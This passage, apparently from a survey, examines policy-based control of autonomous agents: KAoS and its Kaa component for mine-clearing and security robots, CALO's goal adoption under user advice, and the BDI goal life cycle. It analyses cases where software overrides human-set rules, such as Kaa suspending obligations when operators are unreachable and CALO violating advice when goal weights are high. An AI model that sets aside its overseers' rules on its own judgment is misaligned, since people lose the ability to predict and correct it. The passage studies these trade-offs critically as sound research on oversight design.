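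In exchange, the developers got policies that could apply to agents built in very different ways. Brahms's designers, for example, contrasted its activities with the goal-driven approach of other systems, and goals were not among the constructs they used to build its agents. A rule about adopting goals would have had no obvious step to govern in a Brahms agent, but a rule about moving or sending messages could apply to the actions in its workframes. Such a rule could also cover a program whose code only its developer had read.

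That advantage was larger in the coalition than on the space station, where NASA was building the PSA itself. The robot's control software included an automated planner and a component that carried out tasks to reach goals, so its engineers could in principle have made it check with KAoS before it took on or dropped a task. But they would have had to write that connection for this robot's planner and another for the next robot, whereas the KAoS group wanted services that developers could reuse across many agents and applications. *Teamwork-Centered Autonomy for Extended Human-Agent Interaction in Space Applications* (Bradshaw, Acquisti and colleagues, 2004) continued the space work with a focus on teamwork.

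## Kaa and the mine-clearing robots: changing policies while the robots work

Administrators could edit KAoS policies by hand in KPAT, but an operator with four robots may be busy with one while an outdated policy holds up another. The KAoS group therefore added Kaa (KAoS adjustable autonomy), a program that can change policies itself.

Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Policy-Based Coordination in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, expected Kaa to be necessary when the current policies had led, or would probably lead, to failure or poor performance, and no competent and authorized person was available to decide. Kaa then compares the expected utility of making a change with that of changing nothing. It can choose from the four adjustments in the group's model of autonomy, so it can also find help for a robot or alter the robot's surroundings.

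### A robot whose beeper fails

Suppose a policy obliges every robot to beep before it moves, so that it doesn't startle people nearby, and one robot's beeper breaks. The robot can no longer move without violating the policy, so any job that requires movement comes to a halt. The author of the rule probably never intended this. Kaa handles the problem as follows:

1. The robot tries to move, but the beep that the policy requires fails.
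2. KAoS describes the failed action to Kaa.
3. Kaa builds an influence diagram of the situation and uses it to compare the options.
4. If moving silently is the best option, Kaa suspends the obligation and the robot moves. Kaa may reinstate the obligation later, for instance once the beeper works again.

The suspension has the effect of a negative obligation, so a robot whose beeper recovers halfway through the job may still use it.

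An influence diagram, a decision-analysis tool that Howard and Matheson described in 1984, represents a decision as a graph. Its three kinds of node represent the choices available, the uncertain facts that affect how each choice turns out, and the value of the result. An arrow into an uncertain fact or a value shows what that fact or value depends on. An arrow into a choice shows what the decision-maker will know when choosing. To solve the diagram, a program calculates each option's expected utility and picks the one with the highest.

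When the beeper is broken, the main uncertainty is whether anyone is near the robot. Using invented numbers, a completed move scores 10 points if nobody is nearby, but a silent move close to a person scores −60. Giving the job to another robot with a working beeper scores 6, because that robot would have to interrupt its own work. Leaving the obligation in place keeps the robot where it is and scores 0.

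| Option (invented numbers) | Quiet site: 5% chance of a person nearby | Busy site: 20% chance | Busy site, after a camera reports nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the obligation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspend it for this move | **6.5** | −4 | **8.1** |
| Send the other robot | 6 | **6** | 6 |

At the quiet site, suspending the obligation scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60 = 6.5. At the busy site it scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so Kaa should send the other robot or, if there isn't one, keep the obligation.

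The last column shows the effect of an arrow into the choice. Suppose the robot has a camera that detects 90% of people nearby and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when nobody is there. If the camera detects nobody, the chance that someone is nearby falls from 20% to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.72), or about 2.7%. The silent move then becomes the best option even at the busy site.

The outcome also depends on the −60, which somebody had to choose in advance. If it were −75, suspending the obligation at the quiet site would score 5.75 and Kaa would send the other robot. Electric Elves had the same weakness, but its calculation chose the agent's next action, while Kaa's chooses a change to a written rule. People can still read that rule and, if the system informs them, see what Kaa did to it. Bradshaw and colleagues also designed Kaa so that developers could replace the influence diagrams with another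 decision method.

Wording policies more generally could make some of Kaa's interventions unnecessary. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control* (2006), recommend a rule that robots must warn before moving, which lets each robot warn in any way it can, such as by beeping or flashing its lights. A robot with a broken beeper but working lights would then need no exception.

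### Searching for a lane through the mines

*Kaa* (2005), the group's main paper on the program, reports that the group demonstrated it in naval mine-clearing research for the US Office of Naval Research. Before an amphibious landing, the Navy needs a lane through the shallow water that landing craft can use without hitting a mine. The researchers wanted robots to search for the mines, with far fewer people than robots.

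Johnson and colleagues describe a demonstration in which one person managed four robots remotely through a dialogue system. The robots divided the search among themselves and updated each other on their progress. KAoS policies applied at several points:

- If a robot found an object that it could not identify well enough, it had to get help.
- If the robots lost communications, the network software could move some of them to restore the link, but only with the human supervisor's approval.
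- Policies also determined whether a robot was allowed to change roles.
- Once the robots had found a clear lane, the operator made the staging area for the landing craft off limits, and the returning robots drove around it.

The operator imposed the last of these rules while the demonstration was running, and no one had to change the robots' own programs.

The rule about restoring communications is almost a rule about goals. All four robots began with the task of finding a lane, and the network software could give one of them a different task. Johnson and colleagues required approval because the sudden change might alarm the supervisor or harm the mission as a whole. KAoS had no access to the robot's goals, but it didn't need it here, because the new task came from outside the robot as a request to move. A guard could hold that request before the robot acted on it. If the robot had decided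 by itself to stop searching and relay messages, the guard could have observed only its movements.

### Sending a request to Kaa, a person or both

Kaa's developers let a policy's author choose among four ways to handle a request that the policy would otherwise block, rather than assuming that Kaa should always make the decision.

| Arrangement | What happens to a request | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
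| Kaa alone | Kaa decides without asking anyone | Kaa overlooks something that a person would have noticed |
| Human alone | The request waits for a person | The robot stays blocked if nobody answers |
| Human first, then Kaa | A person has a limited time to answer, after which Kaa decides | Kaa takes over a decision that the person wanted to make |
| Kaa first, then human | Kaa decides if it can, and otherwise a person does | Kaa doesn't recognize a case that it should pass on |

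Suppose the link to one of the searching robots fails while another robot is idle, and the policy's author has chosen "human first, then Kaa" with a limit of two minutes. The two minutes are invented, and the request goes through these steps:

1. The network software asks the idle robot to move to a certain point and serve as a relay.
2. The guard intercepts the request and describes it as an action, with the robot, the destination and the purpose.
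3. A classifier finds the policy that covers the request, which requires approval for relay moves.
4. KAoS notifies the operator and starts the clock.
5. If the operator answers within two minutes, that answer stands. If not, the request goes to Kaa.
6. Kaa compares the value of restoring the link with the cost of moving the robot. The robot is idle, so the search loses little, and Kaa will probably approve the move.

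The "human alone" policy has a drawback for this request. The robot needs to move because communications have failed, and that failure may have cut it off from the operator. The policy would then block the move that would let the operator answer. Kaa avoids this problem only if the robot can still reach Kaa, so a copy running next to the operator would not help.

An uncertain mine identification takes the same route. When a robot finds an object it can't classify with enough confidence, the guard holds the classification and KAoS notifies the operator. If the operator doesn't answer in time, Kaa is in a much weaker position than it was with the relay, because it has only the robot's information about the object. It can choose how to handle the uncertainty, but it can't identify the object from a picture.

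Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot thinks an object is 90% likely to be harmless. Marking a mine as harmless loses 1000 points, and moving the lane to avoid the object loses 20. Marking the object harmless has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1000 = 100 points, so Kaa should have the lane moved. Moving the lane remains the better choice until the chance of a mine falls below 2%. With losses like these, a policy's author might let Kaa have the lane moved without approval but require a person to decide whether to call an object harmless.

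"Human first, then Kaa" resembles the five-minute limit that worked so badly in Electric Elves, but Friday had to act on the meeting when time ran out, whereas Kaa can always leave the policy in force. Doing so keeps the robot blocked but does nothing the operator has not approved. That is safe for a robot beside a possible mine, as long as the delay is acceptable.

Johnson and colleagues also expected operators to adjust how much a robot could classify on its own. An operator could restrict a robot at first and relax the policy as they came to trust it, or write a stricter policy for a robot that performed worse than the others. The researchers suggested that the confidence a robot needs before classifying an object could also vary with the environment. Such changes rely on a person's experience of the robots, which an influence diagram includes only if someone has turned it into probabilities.

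### How long a change lasts

Kaa can override a policy once or for a fixed period. Johnson and colleagues describe a one-time override in a separate project on security robots for transportation. An operator had forbidden the robots to enter an area. When Kaa detected a fire there, it allowed robots that could help to enter on that occasion. The prohibition still applied to robots entering for any other reason.

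One-time overrides suit rare events, but a broken beeper affects every move the robot makes, and Kaa would have to repeat its calculation each time. An override for a fixed period, such as an hour, avoids this repetition, but it can outlast the reasons for it. If Kaa suspends the beep while a site is empty and a work party arrives ten minutes later, the robot may move silently among them for the next fifty minutes unless Kaa checks again and ends the override early. Repeating the calculation for every move is slower but would account for the new arrivals.

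In the same project, Kaa also switched between sets of policies as the official US threat level rose from green to yellow to red, changing which actions the robots could take. This use of Kaa was much easier to predict than the others because people had prepared a set of policies for each level. Anyone could have looked up in advance what a robot might do at red, and Kaa only had to monitor the level and apply the matching set.

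A written exception could have covered even the fire. Johnson and colleagues give the wording "don't enter this area, unless there is an emergency". Someone or something would still have had to determine that there was an emergency and which robots could help, as Kaa did, but a person could have decided in advance to put the fire ahead of the prohibition. The case for letting Kaa weigh utilities is stronger where the policy's author cannot list the exceptions, or where the right answer depends on several uncertain facts at once, as with the beeper.

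### Policies that bind Kaa

Kaa is itself subject to policies that limit the adjustments it may make, because every rule would be provisional if Kaa could suspend any of them. KAoS could already express these limits, since it allowed policies about changing policies. For example, an administrator could allow Kaa to suspend the beeping requirement for up to an hour but forbid it to change the boundary of the staging area.

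Johnson and colleagues cite an accident that shows why Kaa should not be able to change some rules. The operators of an unmanned aircraft knew the speed limits for taxiing, but the aircraft had no information about them. When it received an accidental command to taxi at 155 knots, it obeyed. Johnson and colleagues argue that a policy could have added a safety check. That check would be less useful if a program like Kaa could lift it because the operator was slow to answer, since taxiing at 155 knots is just as dangerous when nobody is available.

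These limits bring back part of the original problem, because a policy that Kaa may not change can still stop making sense while everyone is busy. The administrator has to decide for each policy whether a wrong exception would be worse than no exception. It probably would be for the staging area, where landing craft and their crews will arrive, but usually not for the duty to beep.

### The costs in predictability and competence

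Kaa's developers acknowledge that it makes the system less predictable, which is a serious drawback by their own standards. Bradshaw and colleagues list three requirements for people and agents to coordinate well: each must be able to predict what the others will do, they must share the relevant knowledge, and each must be able to redirect the others as conditions change. They recommend policies partly because fixed bounds make agents easier to predict. With Kaa, a robot's behaviour depends both on the policies and on how Kaa might change them. An operator who sends a technician into a zone where robots are forbidden has to consider whether Kaa might let a robot in.

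Temporary overrides and limits on Kaa reduce this uncertainty, and telling people about each change would too. But the operator would need to know about the change before the robot moved, and Kaa does much of its work when the operator is busy or out of contact.

The developers also concede that if Kaa decides when to lift a restriction on a robot, people have to trust Kaa's judgment. They restrict a robot because they do not trust its own judgment in some situation. Kaa may have some advantages over the robot, such as information about what the other robots are doing and which of them have working equipment. But it can consider only the options, facts and values that its designers included. If they did not include the possibility that smoke from a fire would blind the robots' cameras, Kaa would send the robots in without taking it into account. Kaa therefore helps most with events that its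 designers foresaw in general but could not decide how to handle in advance.

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, by Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), describes a later system that learns how much autonomy to use. It models its own proficiency at several levels of autonomy and the feedback that people can give it at each. It updates the model through experience and adjusts its level of autonomy to work as efficiently as possible, taking into account the human help it needs. Basich and colleagues tested the approach in robot delivery and autonomous driving. It would replace some of the numbers that Kaa's designers had to guess. But the system has to learn from experience, and a robot that marks mines as harmless can't make the many small mistakes that a delivery robot can make while learning.

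### What the group demonstrated

Kaa developed quickly. In early 2004, Jung and colleagues had not yet completed the formal model for combining reasoning about the KAoS vocabulary with decision theory. Later that year, Bradshaw and colleagues described Kaa as an initial implementation, and by July 2005 it had been demonstrated in the mine-clearing research.

It is less clear how much Kaa itself did in the four-robot search. Johnson and colleagues credit policies and the human supervisor, and they describe decisions by Kaa only in the security project. The robots were Pioneer 3-ATs, which drive on land, so the demonstration tested how the team coordinated its search but not how the robots would handle surf and real mines. The arrangements for sharing decisions between Kaa and a person are best read as a design that the group had partly tested.

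The group also had no measurements of how much Kaa helped. In 2006 Johnson and colleagues said their next step was to develop quantitative metrics for policy-based control. They did report that checking an action against the policies took around ten milliseconds, and that actions not covered by any policy went ahead without significant delay. These timings show that policies did not slow the robots down, but not that Kaa chose well or saved its operators any trouble.

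The evidence for ordinary KAoS policies on real robots is better. In a NASA project, an astronaut on a simulated spacewalk asked one of two robots to take a picture of him. The robot had to come closer first, but because of an earlier assignment a policy prohibited it from moving, so the request failed. The failure obliged the robot to tell the astronaut and, after checking that he agreed, to try to pass the job to another robot. The second robot then beeped, moved and took the picture.

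KAoS regulated only movement, but its prohibition on moving in effect protected the first robot's existing commitment. Written rules also handled the entire failure. Their author had anticipated that a robot might be unable to do what someone asked, and had decided that the astronaut should then choose what to do. Because the astronaut was there to answer, Kaa was not needed.

By 2008 the group had run a larger exercise on Bravo Pier, an active military pier at the naval air station in Pensacola, Florida. Two people and five robots had to find and catch a person hiding among buoys, pallets and small structures. A commander directed the search remotely, and a lieutenant worked on the pier with some of the robots. When the lieutenant tried to use a robot from outside his team to reach the intruder through a narrow passage, KAoS blocked the request. He asked the commander, who assigned the robot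 to his team so that he could use it. If the commander had been out of contact, Kaa might have made that change instead.

By then Kaa had a companion program, Kab, which worked out backup plans. For example, if a robot had to watch for movement and its camera failed, Kab could suggest that it use sonar or hand the job to another robot. Kaa would compare these plans with a third option, removing the robot's obligation to do the job. That would come close to abandoning a goal on the robot's behalf, but the developers don't report that Kaa did this during the exercise.

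The policies on the pier also regulated how robots took on work. They treated accepting a request as a separate action, and a robot could accept requests only from its team leader or someone higher in the chain of command. Another policy authorized robots to accept actions they had initiated themselves. The robot then had to notify its team leader when it started and when it finished, but it did not have to wait for approval.

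## CALO: an office assistant that proposed goals and waited for permission

CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes), an office assistant from SRI, had less freedom to act on its own initiative than the robots on the pier. When it came up with a goal, it normally suggested it to the user and waited for approval. CALO also made goal adoption more explicit than TIGER did, because it kept the goals it was considering separate from those it had adopted.

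DARPA funded CALO as a five-year project to help office workers who had too many tasks and too much information to track. The component that performed tasks could schedule meetings, plan visits and claim expenses. At first it pursued only the goals its user assigned, but the researchers later extended it to look for other ways to help.

### Why an assigned task is only a candidate

An assistant that adopts everything its user assigns soon faces conflicts, and Myers and Yorke-Smith give several examples. A user asks CALO to buy a computer and register them for a conference, then asks it to register them for a second conference after the money has run out. Another user tells CALO never to change an auditorium booking without consulting them, and later wants a visitor's seminar held in the best room. Standing instructions can also conflict with each other, as when CALO must always ask for permission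 by email but never use email for sensitive purchases.

Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith observe in *A Soft COP Model for Goal Deliberation in a BDI Agent* that BDI programs usually adopted every candidate goal without checking for such conflicts, and reconsidered only when something went wrong during execution. CALO ran on SPARK, which Morley and Myers had designed to have precise formal semantics and still scale to real applications. SPARK stored beliefs and intentions but did not represent desires.

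Myers and Yorke-Smith's delegative BDI model adds the missing stages. People can wish to be thin and also wish to eat chocolate, so the model lets desires conflict. CALO itself has one basic desire, to satisfy its user, and from this it derives a candidate goal for each task the user assigns. Candidate goals can conflict too, but the set of adopted goals has to meet four requirements:

- **Self-consistency:** the adopted goals are consistent with each other. CALO can't adopt both "interview Alice at 9 a.m. on Monday" and "interview Bob at 9 a.m. on Monday" if the user holds interviews one at a time.
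- **Coherence:** they are consistent with each other given the agent's current beliefs. If CALO believes that registration has closed, it can't adopt the goal of registering.
- **Feasibility:** the agent can achieve all of them with the plans it has, alongside its current intentions. This includes having enough money and other resources.
- **Reasonableness:** together, they make sense in light of the agent's beliefs and intentions.

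The first three are strict, whereas adopted goals only "should" be reasonable. The reasonableness requirement applies, for example, when a user orders a laptop, forgets, and orders another the next day. The user may be able to afford both, and the two orders are logically consistent. The second order would be normal for someone in procurement, so the agent needs to know something about its user's job to recognize the request as odd. It would then check with the user instead of simply refusing.

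### Advice about what to do and how

CALO's users influenced these decisions through advice, which Myers and Yorke-Smith define as guidance and preferences about how the agent performs and manages tasks. Goal advice, such as "Attend only one conference this summer" or "Don't invite multiple candidates on the same day", restricts which candidate goals the agent adopts. Execution advice restricts how the agent carries out a goal it has adopted, for example by telling it to fly on a US carrier.

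The division lets a user write a rule about adoption without knowing the agent's plans. In TIGER, a rule about adopting emergencies as goals covered a plan only if the plan's author had given it the right label. Under the delegative model, "attend only one conference this summer" applies to the goal itself, before CALO has chosen flights or hotels.

Users could also give CALO advice like TIGER's permission and consultation requirements. For example, they could require it to get permission before scheduling any meeting after five o'clock, or reserve the choice of flights for themselves.

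### Weighing new goals against old commitments

Many formal models treat goal adoption as a filter that picks out the largest acceptable set of goals. Thangarajah and colleagues object that this puts too much emphasis on the agent's current goals. If a new request matters more than an old one, a good assistant should consider changing the old one, or changing the world so that both become possible. Myers and Yorke-Smith therefore had the agent consider new goals and existing commitments together, in a single decision.

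They describe the agent's mental state as

S = (B, Gᶜ, Gᴬ, I)

where B is its beliefs, Gᶜ its candidate goals, Gᴬ its adopted goals and I its intentions. At the start of each cycle the agent compares the states it could move to next and chooses one. The table shows the moves that Thangarajah and colleagues list for a goal g.

| Move | Candidate goals | Adopted goals | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
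| Consider a new goal | Gain g | No change | No change |
| Reject a candidate | Lose g | No change | No change |
| Adopt a candidate | Lose g | Gain g | No change |
| Adopt a new goal directly | No change | Gain g | No change |
| Suspend | Gain g | Lose g | Lose those that serve g |
| Resume | Lose g | Gain g | Regain those that serve g |
| Modify | No change | g becomes g′ | No change |
| Revoke | No change | Lose g | Lose those that serve g |

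The agent adopts a candidate goal without changing its intentions and commits to a plan later, whereas TIGER's interpreter did both at once. A suspended goal becomes a candidate again, so the agent can return to it, but a revoked goal is removed. Postponing a goal was the change KAoS was most likely to miss, but in CALO it is a separate step that a rule can refer to.

Advice can refer to the whole state, so it can also close the loophole that let TIGER's truck postpone a survey after the supervisor had refused to let it abandon one. Thangarajah and colleagues write "don't drop an intention" as I ⊆ I′, which means that every current intention must remain in the next state. This rules out both suspending and revoking a goal, because both remove the goal's intentions.

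### Two conferences and a laptop

In Myers and Yorke-Smith's worked example, CALO has adopted two goals. It is buying a high-end laptop with general funds, and it is arranging for the user to attend the AAAI conference and its workshops, with a room in the conference hotel. The user now asks, with high priority, to attend another conference, AAMAS. There isn't enough money for all three, so CALO can't adopt the new goal as things stand. It has four options:

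1. Leave AAMAS out.
2. Drop the laptop or the AAAI trip.
3. Cut the AAAI trip to the main conference, which costs a financial penalty.
4. Adopt a new goal, to apply for a departmental travel grant.

The user's advice prohibits the second option. CALO finds the third and fourth equally good, so it follows the strategy its user has set and asks which to choose. The user tells it to do both. CALO now has four adopted goals: the laptop, the shorter AAAI trip, AAMAS and the grant application.

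Nobody assigned the grant application. So even the 2005 model let CALO create a goal, but only to make an assigned goal possible.

Thangarajah and colleagues work through almost the same case, but their agent adopts the AAMAS goal only after it has obtained the grant. This fits the feasibility requirement better, since the department might reject the application. In the 2005 version, CALO adopts the AAMAS goal immediately, which is feasible only if the savings on the shorter trip are enough or if CALO counts on money it doesn't have yet. A user may still prefer to take that risk. In one of the developers' later scenarios, a user confident of getting a grant tells the agent to go ahead with a conference registration before the answer arrives.

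The third option also shows that the wording of the advice matters, because the user loses the workshops even though the advice was not to drop anything. The formula I ⊆ I′ allows this change if a shortened trip counts as the same intention, but forbids it if the agent replaces the old intention with a new one, as it does in the 2005 version.

More selective advice would bar the agent from cancelling any intention that is more than 70% complete. In Thangarajah and colleagues' version, the laptop purchase is 90% complete and the first conference trip is 25% complete, so the agent could cancel the trip but not the purchase. That seems sensible, though the user must rely on the agent's estimate of its own progress.

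### When CALO could go against advice

Advice in this model is a soft constraint, so the agent can violate it at a cost. Thangarajah and colleagues treat each decision as a constraint optimization problem, in which a program looks for the best choice subject to a set of restrictions. In their simplest version, the score of a possible next state s is

F(s) = v(s) + f(s)

Here f is the sum of the user's weights for the adopted goals. The other term, v, measures how well the move respects the constraints on a scale from 0 to 1, and equals the lowest score for any single constraint.

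Suppose the laptop has a weight of 0.3, AAAI 0.5 and AAMAS 0.9 (all numbers here are invented). The grant deadline has passed and the AAAI booking can't be shortened, so CALO has to leave AAMAS out or drop an intention. Obeying the advice gives v = 1, and dropping an intention gives v = 0.2.

| Choice (invented numbers) | Advice score v | Goal weights f | Total | Total if AAMAS has a weight of 1.5 |
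|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave AAMAS out | 1 | 0.8 | **1.8** | 1.8 |
| Drop the laptop | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | **2.2** |
| Drop AAAI | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

With the original weights, CALO follows the advice. If the user gives AAMAS a weight of 1.5, CALO drops the laptop intention despite the advice. The user may be pleased with this, but can no longer rely on "don't drop an intention" to predict what the agent will do. Thangarajah and colleagues also mention a stricter method, which compares the advice scores first and uses the goals only to break ties. CALO would then keep the laptop intention whatever weight AAMAS had. Electric Elves ranked its users' constraints above utility in much the same way.

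Like Friday, the agent consults its user when no option is clearly best. In an example from Myers and Yorke-Smith, it asks whether to give up the laptop so that the user can go to both conferences. When one option is clearly best, the agent makes even a serious decision without asking, unless the user has said in advance that they want to make such decisions.

The agent also has to decide how long to think. Myers and Yorke-Smith let it ignore some criteria, such as how much of an intention is complete, and stop after ten milliseconds. Thangarajah and colleagues have it first check whether deliberating is worthwhile. They left open whether it would be practical for an agent to solve such problems in every cycle, and they report no experiments.

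Myers and Yorke-Smith implemented their framework by extending SPARK, but in 2005 they were still working on the check for sufficient resources, which the conference example depends on. By 2007, CALO could estimate the minimum and maximum resources a task might use by examining the different ways of carrying it out. If money was short, it warned the user and suggested remedies.

### Goals nobody had assigned

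A user with too much to do may not notice that CALO could help, and the delegative model gives the agent no reason to mention it. In *Proactive Behavior of a Personal Assistive Agent*, Myers and Yorke-Smith (2007) argued that an assistant should act on its own initiative, anticipating its user's needs, problems and opportunities. CALO already sent reminders and warned about unsuitable requests, but its developers had programmed each of these behaviours separately. Myers and Yorke-Smith wanted a general way for the agent to work out what would be helpful.

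*The Design of a Proactive Personal Agent for Task Management* (Yorke-Smith, Saadati and colleagues, 2012) describes the resulting system, which the group first presented in 2009. The system adds a layer above the ordinary BDI agent. This layer identifies actions that might help and decides when it would be appropriate to perform them.

Assistance patterns are rules that detect an opportunity to help and produce a candidate goal. They depend on both the agent's beliefs about what its user is doing and the state of the world. A component called the Suggestion Manager then filters the candidates, so a pattern alone can't make the agent adopt a goal.

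The following pattern is an illustration, except that its last condition comes from CALO's design. It applies when:

- the user has a task on their to-do list,
- CALO knows a step toward that task which it can perform itself,
- nobody has performed the step yet, and
- no advice prohibits CALO from performing it.

Suppose the user has to prepare for a project review on Thursday, and CALO can collect the presenters' slides from a shared folder. All four conditions hold, so the pattern produces a candidate goal of collecting them. If the Suggestion Manager lets the goal through, CALO offers to collect the slides. If the user accepts, CALO adopts the goal and carries it out like any task the user assigned.

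If the user once told CALO to stay out of that folder, the fourth condition fails and the pattern produces nothing. Advice is a strict condition here, so even a very useful step can't outweigh it. The drawback is that the user never hears about the step, even if they wrote the advice two years ago for a different project and it is now in the way. Under a permission requirement like TIGER's, CALO would have asked the user, but that would have interrupted them.

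### Two tasks arrive, one from the manager

By default, every assistance pattern leads to a suggestion. CALO acts without asking only if advice allows it, such as advice covering tasks the user's manager has delegated.

Suppose a user called Ana has told CALO, "Go ahead with tasks that my manager delegates to me." Her manager then asks her for last quarter's travel spending figures by Friday, and a colleague in another department asks her for the same figures for a talk. CALO can compile them from the expense records.

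| Stage | Manager's request | Colleague's request |
|---|---|---|
| Does a pattern apply? | Yes, CALO can compile the figures | Yes, CALO can compile the figures |
| Does any advice prohibit the step? | No | No |
| Does any advice let CALO act alone? | Yes | No |
| What CALO does | Adopts the goal and compiles the figures | Suggests compiling them and waits |
| What happens if Ana is away all week | The figures are ready | CALO does nothing |

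The two cases differ only in who asked for the work. Ana's advice doesn't account for how risky a step is. If her manager asked her to get a new projector, the same advice would seem to let CALO order one, while a harmless lookup for her colleague still had to wait. She could add "never spend money without asking me", but the pattern for ordering equipment would then produce no proposal, even for her manager. For CALO to ask her before each purchase, she would have to limit the original permission to tasks that cost nothing and leave purchases to the default.

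The advice also gives Ana's manager some control over her agent, because CALO may start any task the manager delegates before Ana has looked at it. Ana probably wants this from an assistant, but it relies on CALO correctly identifying where a task came from. If the manager forwards the colleague's message, CALO could classify it as a delegated task or as the colleague's request, and would behave differently in each case.

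In the last row, Ana's silence has the same effect as a refusal, whereas Friday's early time limit let the agent take over when a user didn't respond. CALO could wait for an answer because the goals it proposed were optional. If Ana ignores a suggestion, she only misses some help, but a Friday user who didn't respond could leave colleagues waiting in a meeting room.

### What counts as a safe action

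An agent that acts on its own initiative should at least avoid doing damage. Yorke-Smith and colleagues proposed stricter and looser definitions of a safe action. Under one, an action is safe if the agent can reverse it without any loss.

Adding a label to a document passes this test because CALO can remove the label, but sending an email fails because CALO can't take back what the recipient has read. Many office tasks fall in between. CALO can easily withdraw a meeting invitation, but a colleague may already have turned down other work because of it. Friday's repeated short delays were also easy to undo in the calendar, but they still inconvenienced colleagues. The definition therefore works only if "no cost" includes costs to other people.

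An action can also stop being reversible. A hotel may allow free cancellation until Friday and charge the full price after that. If CALO books a room on Monday and the user doesn't notice until Saturday, it is too late to cancel for free, even though the booking was safe when CALO made it. Telling the user promptly is part of what makes such a booking safe.

A stricter definition could admit only actions that change nothing, such as looking up a train time. Nothing would then need to be undone, but a user might still object to some of these actions. For example, searching a colleague's shared files changes nothing, but the colleague may mind. Safety in this sense concerns an action's effects, so users still need advice to rule out things they don't want done.

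### Rules in place of theories

Yorke-Smith and colleagues based the assistance patterns on a theory of proactivity, which describes what users want and what makes an action helpful. The developers compiled the theory into the patterns, so CALO did not reason with the theory itself while it ran. It only had to check a few conditions, rather than predict the results of every action it considered, compare them with its user's desires and judge whether the help was worth an interruption.

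A developer can also read a pattern and see when it will apply, unlike the table that Friday used. But the pattern reflects what its author judged safe and helpful when they wrote it. If an author treats hotel bookings as safe because the usual hotel doesn't charge for cancellations, and the hotel then introduces a fee, the pattern keeps producing the same candidate goal. An agent that applied the definition each time could take the fee into account if it knew about it. When CALO had to ask first, the harm was limited because the user could still decline. Advice that let CALO act alone removed that protection, so users depended most on the developers' judgment when they no longer checked suggestions themselves.

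There is little evidence of how this worked in practice. Fifteen people used early prototypes of CALO's task and time management for a week, and the developers refined the design in response, but by 2007 they had not evaluated it comprehensively. Purchases and conference registrations were still simulated then, so CALO was not yet spending real money. The abstract of the 2012 article describes an implementation in a desktop assistant but mentions no evaluation. The most informative figures would be how often users accepted a suggestion and how many later let CALO act alone.

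## One goal-adoption rule written for four systems

Suppose a supervisor gives an agent this instruction:

> Adopt rescue tasks of severity 5 or less alone. Get approval above that. Never drop a survey of priority above 3 without approval.

A person would probably understand the rule at once, but TIGER, KAoS, CALO and Electric Elves each need their own version. The four versions below are illustrations, since none of the developers wrote this rule. CALO and Electric Elves did office work, so their versions assume that someone has rebuilt the systems to control a relief truck.

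### What counts as adopting or dropping a goal

*An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2013) describes the changes an agent can make to a goal from the moment the agent first considers it. Morley had co-developed TIGER, and the other three authors had written the constraint model of how an assistant like CALO chooses its goals.

In this goal life cycle, a candidate goal is Pending. When the agent activates it, the goal becomes Active and the agent looks for a plan. The agent can also suspend, drop, or abort a goal. Dropping a goal discards it at once, while aborting it requires a clean-up first, such as telling mission control that a Mars rover is giving up an experiment.

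| Transition | Effect | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consider | The goal becomes a candidate | No |
| Activate (adopt) | The agent starts to pursue the goal | Only for rescues |
| Suspend | The agent pauses work on the goal | No |
| Resume | The goal becomes a candidate again or goes straight back to Active | No |
| Abort | The agent cleans up, then discards the goal | Only for surveys above priority 3 |
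| Drop | The agent discards the goal at once | Only for surveys above priority 3 |
| Create a subgoal | A step in a plan becomes a new candidate goal | Unclear |

Taken literally, the rule would make a truck ask before dropping a survey it had finished. In the life cycle, an agent drops a goal when the goal succeeds, when it fails, or when the agent decides to give it up. The supervisor presumably cares about the third case, but if the other two were exempt, the truck could still drop an unfinished survey without asking. Harland and colleagues have the agent drop a goal of this kind if it can't find a plan for it, partly because suspended goals might otherwise pile up. If a bridge collapsed and the truck knew no other route, the survey would therefore count as failed, and the truck would drop it without approval.

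For an abort, the approval has to come before the clean-up begins. After that, the agent can no longer keep or suspend the goal.

The rule leaves open how to handle suspended goals, and this gap matters. *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, by Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, describes a robot called Alpha that is searching an area for survivors of an air crash. Alpha leaves its search three times to help survivors. The second time, another robot manages without it and Alpha turns back. After the third, Alpha has to recharge its battery before it can continue searching.

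If the search counts as a survey of priority 5 and every rescue has a severity of 4, Alpha never has to ask for approval, although its search stops three times. If the rescues had a severity of 7, Alpha would need approval for each but could still abort the second one without asking. The rule protects surveys from an agent that gives up too easily, but not rescues, even those a supervisor has approved.

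Suspending a goal can also undo work. In *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents*, Harland, Morley and colleagues (2015) imagine CALO helping an employee, Alice, submit a paper. CALO has asked Alice's manager to clear the paper for publication. If Alice puts the paper on hold, CALO has to withdraw that request and send a new one when she returns to it. They also recommend that an agent reconsider a suspended goal before resuming it, because the travel money may no longer be available. An approval can go out of date in the same way, since a supervisor who let a truck leave for a rescue at noon may not want it to resume that rescue at dusk.

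### Subgoals of an approved goal

Suppose the supervisor approves a rescue of severity 7. On the way, the truck needs to refuel, and then it can't get through until it has freed some people from a collapsed house, a rescue of severity 8. Refueling and the second rescue are now subgoals of the approved rescue. In the life cycle, a subgoal starts as a candidate like any other goal, so a check on activation would apply to both.

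The rule doesn't cover getting fuel, but read literally it covers the second rescue, so the truck has to stop and ask. The supervisor may feel they have already answered, or may be glad to be asked because the second rescue will take all night. The instruction doesn't settle this. One could add that approval for a goal extends to its subgoals, except for rescues more severe than the approved one. The system would then have to record which goal each subgoal serves.

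Some new goals come from managing old ones. CALO adopts the goal of withdrawing the clearance request because it has suspended another goal. A broad rule such as "ask before adopting anything" would delay this clean-up too.

Maintenance goals are another source. They aim to keep a condition true, such as a battery charge of at least 10%. When the charge falls too low, or the agent predicts that it will, the agent adopts a recovery goal that becomes active immediately. A truck could therefore leave a survey to recharge without deliberating about whether it should.

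### Where the rule would attach

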